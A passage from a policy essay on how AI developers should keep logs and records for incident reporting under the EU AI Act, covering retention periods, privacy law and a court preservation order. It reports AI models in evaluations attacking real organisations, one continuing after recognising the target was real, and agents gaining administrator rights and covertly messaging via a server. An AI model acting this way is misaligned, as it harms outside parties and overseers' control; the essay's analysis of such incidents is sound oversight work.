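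In the warehouse case, suppose the user sent his requests from 1 to 30 March, the assistant's builder complains on 10 April, and the provider deletes conversations after 30 days. If the provider puts a hold on deletion the day it receives the complaint, it saves the requests from 11 March onwards. If it first spends ten days confirming that its model was involved, it saves only those from 21 March onwards, half as many days.

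A hold on deleting records should require less evidence than a report. A signatory reports when it suspects its model's involvement "with reasonable likelihood", but it can order a hold after a single plausible complaint and lift it if the complaint proves wrong. The order has to reach contractors, the builders of affected products and any engineers about to wipe machines.

The retention rule in Measure 9.4 helps only after this point. Signatories keep documentation of the relevant information they gathered under Commitment 9 for at least five years from the date of the incident or of the documentation, whichever is later. If an incident happens on 1 March 2027 and the company completes its analysis on 1 June, it keeps the analysis until at least 1 June 2032.

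The five-year retention period applies only to information gathered under the commitment, so if nobody has connected a conversation with an incident, the company may delete it on its normal schedule. Once an investigator copies the conversation into the incident file, the period applies, subject to other EU law. It is less clear whether the period covers near misses, because the measure concerns information about serious incidents.

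Ezell and colleagues would lengthen the default retention period where incidents are more likely or more severe, for example when agents help with financial decisions, use people's accounts or view content about weapons. They would also limit which customers can opt out of having any data stored, which could reduce some kinds of misuse.

### Anthropic's search of its stored runs

Stored records let a developer find incidents that it missed at the time. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review that the company began on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face intrusion. Anthropic searched 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. By the next day it had identified six runs, from three incidents, in which Claude had broken into real organisations' systems.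 The earliest dated from April, but Anthropic had not looked at its records closely enough to find it sooner.

The runs were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a practice network and find hidden text. The prompt told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the test environment. In four runs, Claude attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, it published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. In the last, it scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

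Anthropic reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything. A search of news reports and complaints would probably have found nothing either, so without the stored runs these break-ins might never have been discovered. If the company had kept runs for only 30 days, it would already have deleted the ones from April.

However, the runs had been available for months. Anthropic acknowledges that it and Irregular could have reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly, and that monitoring the logs in real time would have helped reveal the problem sooner. Occasional spot checks would probably have missed it, because it occurred in only six of 141,006 runs. Someone who read 1,000 runs at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing any of the six. The review worked because staff checked every run for something specific, which they thought to look for only after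 another company's incident.

The stored reasoning also revealed differences that would not have appeared in a list of actions. In all four runs against the first company, Claude Opus 4.7 eventually recognised that the target was real but did not stop. Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package would be a real attack if this were the real internet, then convinced itself that it was in a simulation. An internal research model concluded that its target was real and stopped. Anthropic warns against drawing firm conclusions from three isolated incidents, but each incident would lead to a different root cause analysis.

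Anthropic's account attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding but doesn't describe what the two companies had told each other. A written agreement on who would close the connection, and a record of who had checked it, would provide that information.

The account also depends on Anthropic's reading of records that outsiders had not yet seen. Anthropic describes the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment. That may be right, but a company that sells the models has a reason to prefer that conclusion. Anthropic said it was in talks with METR about an independent review with access to all the transcripts, and promised to publish one transcript, lightly redacted.

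### OpenAI's framework for flagging misbehaviour

Anthropic's problem was that nobody had looked. At OpenAI, staff had noticed agents using the Artifactory server as a message board weeks before the Hugging Face attack, but their warning did not reach the right people in a form they understood. The framework OpenAI published on 16 September 2026 provides a way to report such observations.

When an employee flags a case, OpenAI's senior safety and alignment leaders decide whether it needs further investigation, according to The Indian Express. Investigators establish what happened, what they still don't know and whether anyone outside the company was affected. Each case goes into one of three tracks, according to Gulf News. Two have publication targets, of six and twelve business days. The third has no timetable and is for complex cases, particularly those involving third parties, according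 to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026).

The framework improves on OpenAI's earlier practice. In a statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI flags six instances of misaligned behaviour of AI models*, the company admits that it often waited until it could combine several cases in one report, or included them in the documentation for a new model. It now intends to publish before it has fully explained or fixed the behaviour. A flag also creates a dated record that someone at the company knew about the behaviour, which is useful when a legal deadline depends on when the company became aware.

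Publication doesn't replace a report to the AI Office. A company could meet the targets of six and twelve business days (at least eight and sixteen calendar days) and still miss the Code's deadlines of five and fifteen days.

The main weakness is that OpenAI alone decides what qualifies. It receives each flag, investigates it and chooses whether to publish, and no outsider sees the cases it rejects. OpenAI released six accounts with the framework and says it observed the behaviour in the last six months, but The Indian Express dates one case to October 2025, eleven months before publication. Either one of the dates is wrong or OpenAI noticed the case long after it happened.

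OpenAI can reply that it is doing more than the law requires and that somebody has to make the first judgement. It says it plans to develop more objective criteria with other developers, outside researchers, standards bodies and regulators. It also argued in early September that neither it nor the AI community had a clear standard for reporting misalignment. The Next Web objected that OpenAI had signed one, the Code. Both have a point, since the Code sets deadlines for serious incidents but has no category for a model that hides a mistake and harms nobody. If OpenAI kept every rejected flag with the reason for rejecting it, and showed the list to an authority on request, it would answer much of the criticism without publishing anything.

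### The warehouse attack with and without records

A single report illustrates the value of these processes. In the warehouse attack described earlier, twelve accounts send requests between 1 and 30 March, and the damage occurs on 31 March. On 10 April, the assistant's builder complains to the provider.

In the first scenario, the provider deletes conversations after 30 days and does not log model versions or safeguard settings. The complaint contains no identifier and stays in a support queue until 20 May, three weeks after the last request was due for deletion. In the second scenario, the provider keeps conversations about industrial equipment for 180 days and has logged its safeguards and near misses all along. Its complaint form has a field for an identifier, and staff order a hold on deletion the same day.

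| Item in the report | Without the records | With the records |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | Damage on 31 March, start unknown | First request on 1 March, damage on 31 March |
| Harm and victim | Cooling equipment, warehouse's owner | The same |
| Chain of events | Only the last step | Requests from twelve accounts, the finished program, the attack |
| Model involved | Product name only | The exact version for each request |
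| Material on its involvement | None, apart from billing records | Prompts, outputs and use of tools |
| Response | Closed the account named in the complaint | Closed all twelve accounts and restarted the screening program |
| Recommendations | A general warning | A warning about splitting requests and the trick of wording |
| Root cause | Empty | Screening off from 9 to 19 March because nobody restarted it after an update |
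| Patterns and near misses | Empty | Forty similar attempts blocked in January and February |

The first report contains little that the warehouse's owner couldn't have told the AI Office. The second is more complete than a real one would be, because the builder's logs might well have gaps even if the provider's were perfect.

The second report is also much more damaging to the company that sends it, because it reveals a lapse and forty warnings. If the screening program had been running throughout, the same records would have shown that the company was careful. The first report could have come from a careful or a careless company. Careful companies therefore have a good reason to keep these records, although careless companies have a reason to keep very few.

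The AI Office can reduce the careless company's advantage by asking what rules the company had on logging and deletion before the incident. A signatory should be able to answer, because Measure 10.1 requires it to keep track of its processes for mitigating risk, and the Code's glossary includes incident reporting processes among these.

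## What recording in advance costs, and how far it should go

According to the tenth recital, companies should record information about an incident beforehand because it may otherwise be lost. This follows only if the records are useful enough to justify the burden of keeping them. Almost anything might one day help an investigator, so without a limit the same argument would justify storing every word that users type. The recital makes a narrower claim, that the risk of loss justifies "processes and measures", and the third recital of the European Commission's text adds that the level of detail in documentation should be proportionate to the systemic risk. Neither recital sets a retention period or identifies which conversations are worth keeping.

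A log of model versions, safeguard settings and the reasons for changing them is easy to justify, because it takes up little space and contains almost nothing about users. Apart from the fear of lawsuits, the objections to recording mainly concern conversations and agents' transcripts, which are the records investigators need most and users most want deleted.

### Privacy law

Under the GDPR, a company may collect only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose (data minimisation) and may keep it in identifiable form only as long as that purpose requires (storage limitation). Fines for breaching these principles can reach 4% of worldwide annual turnover, compared with up to 3% under the AI Act, so a company could in theory be fined more for logging too much than too little.

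The GDPR allows processing that a legal obligation requires, and Article 55 of the AI Act imposes such an obligation. This justifies keeping a file on a known incident. It is a weak justification for storing millions of ordinary conversations in case one of them matters, because Article 55 covers only relevant information about serious incidents. The Code goes into more detail, but it is voluntary and so not a legal obligation. A provider would more likely have to rely on its legitimate interest in safety and weigh that against its users' interests, which gets harder as the log gets longer. It would need a further justification for health data.

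The best reply is that a provider can keep everything briefly and a small part for longer. Suppose a provider handles a million conversations a day. If it keeps them all for two years, it holds 730 million. If it deletes them after 30 days, except for the 1% that its filters flag, which it keeps for two years, it holds about 37 million, roughly a twentieth as many.

The provider can also replace account names with random codes and store the key to the codes elsewhere. An employee who browsed the log would then learn less, and an investigator could still see that one account had sent a series of requests without knowing whose it was. The data remain personal under the GDPR, since anyone with the key can identify the user, and people often name themselves in what they write.

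Customers who contract for zero retention are a harder case, because the provider has promised to store nothing. The provider could ask them to keep their own logs for a minimum period, with an identifier for each request, so that at least one copy exists. That works for a hospital with a faulty assistant, but not for a customer who is misusing the model and would rather not keep logs.

### The order to preserve ChatGPT logs

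In 2025 an American court overrode OpenAI's deletion policy for several months. The New York Times and other publishers are suing the company for copyright infringement, and allege that people use ChatGPT to read their articles without paying. In January they asked the court to order OpenAI to preserve all its output logs. Magistrate Judge Ona T. Wang refused, but asked whether OpenAI could separate or anonymise the chats users had asked it to delete.

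When the publishers asked again in May, OpenAI still had not said whether it would take such steps. On 13 May, Wang (2025) ordered the company in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* to preserve and segregate all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even if a user or a privacy law required deletion. Three days later, Wang declined to reconsider the order.

The order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT and most business API customers, according to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025). It did not affect ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu or customers with zero retention.

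OpenAI objected in a filing of 3 June. It argued that users tell ChatGPT about their finances, illnesses and relationships because they can delete what they wrote, and that full compliance would take months of engineering time. It also said that the publishers had no evidence that people who read articles through ChatGPT were more likely to delete their chats, and that it had already offered them a sample of the tens of billions of chats it kept anyway.

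District Judge Sidney Stein rejected the objection on 26 June. He thought it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they had infringed copyright, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data in IP Suit* (2025). Belanger's *NYT to start searching deleted ChatGPT logs after beating OpenAI in court* (2025) reports that Stein also suggested OpenAI's user agreement allowed it to keep data for legal proceedings.

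Two users tried to join the case to oppose the order. Belanger reports in another article that Wang rejected the first user's request because he had filed on behalf of his company without a lawyer. The second argued that the case raised new constitutional questions about privacy, and Wang answered that her order did not create a mass surveillance programme. Briefly's summary of that article also quotes Corynne McSherry, legal director of the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, who warned that the order was a risk to privacy "in itself and as a precedent".

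Wang had told the parties in May that the data would not become public and that the order was "not forever", according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge Seeks to Allay OpenAI Privacy Concerns in Copyright Case* (2025). The order lasted about four and a half months. The US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) ended the duty to preserve new logs on 26 September but required OpenAI to keep the logs it had already set aside.

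The settlement was narrower than the original order. *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* (Maatman, Donoho and Ryan) reports that it excluded requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, but added a requirement to keep preserving data from certain listed accounts. OpenAI says the remaining data are in a separate system that only a small, audited legal and security team can access.

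The order was issued for a lawsuit, not a safety inquiry, so it is only an indirect guide to incident records. Still, restricted access did not satisfy the users who objected, because they had expected OpenAI to delete their chats, not just limit who could read them. A provider that plans to keep conversations for safety reasons should tell users before they start one.

The case also suggests that a company can preserve the essential records quickly. OpenAI estimated that full compliance would take months of work, but it began preserving text prompts and outputs almost at once, and Wang accepted that as enough. Maatman and colleagues advise companies to build systems that can pause deletion for one user, region or product. A provider that receives a complaint about one coding assistant could then save that assistant's conversations and keep deleting all others on the normal schedule.

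Pausing deletion does not recover data that has already been deleted. In *Daily News LP v. Microsoft*, one of the publishers' related cases, the court had samples drawn from preserved chats dated 14 April to 14 May 2025. The starting date fits OpenAI's practice of completing deletions within 30 days, since chats deleted much earlier would no longer have existed when the preservation order came.

### Security and volume

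Stored conversations are also a target for thieves because they contain passwords, medical details and business plans. Stolen logs of attacks are more dangerous, because they can include working attack commands and the exact wording that got past a safeguard. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents obtained administrator rights over some of the company's own servers, so a developer has to protect its logs from the models it is testing as well as from outsiders.

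A provider can strip out passwords before it stores a conversation, encrypt the rest, and write agents' logs to storage that the agents cannot alter. These measures lower the risk, but only deletion removes it, so security is another reason to store 37 million conversations rather than 730 million.

Another objection is that nobody will read the records. Both sides in the New York case accepted that they could analyse OpenAI's tens of billions of chats only by sampling. OpenAI claimed that the publishers had implicitly conceded that at least 99.994% of the data they wanted preserved was irrelevant to their case. The remaining 0.006% of 10 billion conversations would still be 600,000 conversations.

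People investigating an incident usually need one particular conversation, and a random sample of 20 million from 10 billion has only a 0.2% chance of including it. A provider therefore can't resolve the complaint about volume by keeping a random sample and deleting the rest.

A record can still be useful if nobody reads it at first. Anthropic found its three break-ins in runs that had been in storage for months, once it knew what to search for. Staff need to be able to search the log by time, account, model version and tool, so a smaller log with those fields is more useful than a huge one without them.

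Filters reduce the volume, but they also flag harmless conversations. Suppose that 10 of the provider's million daily conversations are dangerous, and that its filter catches 9 of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. The filter then flags about 10,000 conversations a day, of which roughly one in 1,100 is dangerous. Nearly all the conversations that the provider keeps for two years would belong to people who did nothing wrong, so the provider should have a second check that removes obvious false alarms.

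### Open-weight models

This assumes that the provider runs the model. When a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can download them and run the model on their own machines, as Hugging Face did with GLM-5.2 after the July attack. The provider then can't see the prompts or outputs. It must still report serious incidents, because the AI Act exempts open-source providers from some documentation rules but not from Article 55.

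Such a provider can still keep the model's training and evaluation records, a record of the safeguards it shipped and the known ways around them, and a digital fingerprint of each file it released. If police seize a computer after an attack, the fingerprint shows whether the model on it is an unaltered copy of a particular release. If a user has retrained the model, the fingerprint will differ, and the provider would have to compare the weights or the model's behaviour instead, with less certainty.

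The developer can also log its own hosted version, if it has one, and ask the cloud companies that host the model to pass on complaints. Other conversations will take place on those companies' servers or on users' own computers, and a criminal who wants no record will run the model on their own computer.

So the tenth recital's argument is weakest for conversations with open-weight models, because no process the provider sets up could capture them. It is stronger for records made before release. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) points out that developers cannot easily recall or patch an openly released model that turns out to have dangerous capabilities. An inquiry can then examine mostly what the company knew on the day of release.

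### The incentive not to record

Records can be used against the companies that keep them, which is the objection companies are least likely to make in public. In the New York case, Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million chat logs with identifying details removed, and in December 2025 she refused to reconsider, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025). Zero-retention conversations were never at risk of disclosure, so a cautious lawyer could conclude that keeping no logs is safest.

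Wei and Heim cite research by Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023) suggesting that firms may deliberately document less if they fear the documents will turn up in litigation. They also cite a survey in which 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to file incident reports if the reports were protected from discovery. These are stated intentions, and they concern reports rather than the records behind them, but the motive is the same fear of litigation.

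The recital's two claims are connected because a company that fears punishment for its reports has a reason both to stay silent and to avoid collecting the information an honest report would contain. If the company stays silent after an incident, an authority can still demand the evidence later, but there will be much less of it if the company chose not to keep records.

A small calculation shows how the law can change this. Suppose a record is worth 2 units to a company if it shows that the company took care, and costs it 3 if it shows the opposite. If c is the probability that it shows care, keeping the record pays when

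2c > 3 × (1 − c),

which means when c is above 60%. If a missing record costs the company 1 unit, because a court or authority holds the gap against it, the threshold falls to 40%. If the law instead reduces the cost of a damaging record from 3 to 2, the threshold is 50%. With both changes it is 25%. Careful companies keep records under any of these rules, so the changes matter for companies that are unsure what their records would show.

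Legal protection for reports may do little to reduce the harm a damaging record can do to a company, because even a strong clause like CIRCIA's lets legal opponents obtain the underlying logs. Such protection therefore encourages reporting more than recordkeeping. To get companies to keep records, lawmakers have to rely more on penalizing gaps.

American courts can tell a jury to presume that lost electronic records were unfavourable to the party that lost them. Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 37(e) allows this only if the party should have preserved the records for litigation, failed to take reasonable steps to do so, and meant to deprive its opponent of them. A company therefore doesn't risk this instruction if it deletes every chat after 30 days, before it has any reason to expect a lawsuit, or if it never made the record.

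European law has a similar gap, because the Product Liability Directive's presumption of a defect applies only when a company withholds evidence it has. Kierans and colleagues describe a further presumption in the proposed AI Liability Directive, which the Commission abandoned in 2025. If a provider disobeyed an order to disclose evidence about a high-risk system, courts would have presumed that the provider breached its duty of care unless it proved otherwise.

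A duty to document closes more of the gap because it applies before anyone expects a lawsuit. Article 55 contains such a duty, but the AI Office has to notice that a record is missing before it can punish the developer.

Under American negligence law, an AI company may also be unable to excuse poor logging by saying that its competitors log no better. Kierans and colleagues recall a 1932 case about a tugboat that had no working radio receiver and lost its cargo in a storm. Most tugs had no receiver, but the court still found a breach of the duty of care, because a receiver was cheap compared with the cargo. The analogy with logging is imperfect, since a radio would have warned the crew of the storm, whereas a log doesn't prevent the first incident. It is stronger for a second incident that the company could have prevented if it had been able to explain the first.

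Kierans and colleagues would rather reward documentation. Their proposal is modelled on the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which caps the US nuclear industry's liability for an accident at the maximum insurance available to it. A federal body would certify AI developers that document their safety work thoroughly, and certified developers would have their liability capped. The records would also help a careful developer prove that it had been careful. They cite research in which judges, lawyers and insurers confirmed that good governance records can reduce a nuclear operator's liability.

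The evidence comes from other industries, and nobody has tried the scheme on AI. A cap also leaves victims of a very large incident without full compensation, and Kierans and colleagues acknowledge that it does not reduce the danger. They also recognize the risk of paperwork for its own sake, citing a study of Japanese nuclear regulation before the Fukushima disaster that found "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge behind formal compliance. A certificate would have to depend on whether a company records its failures, because a developer could otherwise produce extensive records of only its successes.

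### Three policies compared after 90 days

Suppose a pharmacy chain builds a medication assistant on a provider's model. On 25 May a patient tells the assistant that she has kidney disease. The pharmacy's software should carry that fact into later conversations but doesn't. On 1 June she asks about a painkiller, and the assistant recommends a dose that is dangerous for her. She spends a week in hospital. Nobody connects this with the assistant until 30 August, 90 days after the advice, when the pharmacy contacts the provider.

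The provider handles a million conversations a day. Its filter missed the earlier conversation but flagged the one on 1 June because it was about a dose. The same failure affected 40 other patients. The filter flagged 30 of their conversations and missed 10, including 3 from the last 30 days. Under all three policies, the provider keeps a log of model versions and safeguard settings.

| | Keep everything for two years | Keep everything for 30 days, flagged conversations for two years | Keep no conversations by default |
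|---|---|---|---|
| The patient's conversations | Both | Only that of 1 June | Neither |
| What the provider can explain | The software lost a fact that the patient had given | The model did not know about her kidneys, but not why | Which version was running |
| Other patients it can find | 40 | 33 | None |
| Conversations in storage | 730 million | About 37 million | None |
| What a thief or litigant could obtain | Two years of every user's conversations | A month of everyone's, plus the flagged ones | Almost nothing about users |
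| Main legal difficulty | Justifying the log under the GDPR, above all for health data | Justifying the flagged store, which is mostly false alarms | Showing that it documented enough under Article 55 |

Keeping no records gives users the most privacy, but after an incident like this one the provider can't tell whether its model gave the advice unless the pharmacy kept a copy. It also can't help the pharmacy warn the other 40 patients, who might have accepted a little less privacy in exchange for a warning. The provider could answer every question in this case if it kept everything, but it would then hold 730 million conversations, nearly all of which no investigator will ever need.

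The middle policy is the most defensible, but it depends heavily on the filter, which catches three quarters of such conversations. In one case out of four, the provider would also have lost the record of the dangerous advice. Even in this case, the provider lost the conversation of 25 May, so it cannot say whether the pharmacy's software failed or the patient never mentioned her kidneys.

That conversation was only a week old when the filter flagged the next one. The provider could have kept it under a rule to save an account's conversations from the previous 30 days whenever one is flagged. If a flagged account has 20 of these on average, applying the rule to every flag would raise the number of stored conversations from 37 million to about 177 million. Applying it only to flags about medication, assuming they are one in twenty, would raise the number to about 44 million. The provider would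 then have both of the patient's conversations, but it would still miss seven of the other patients.
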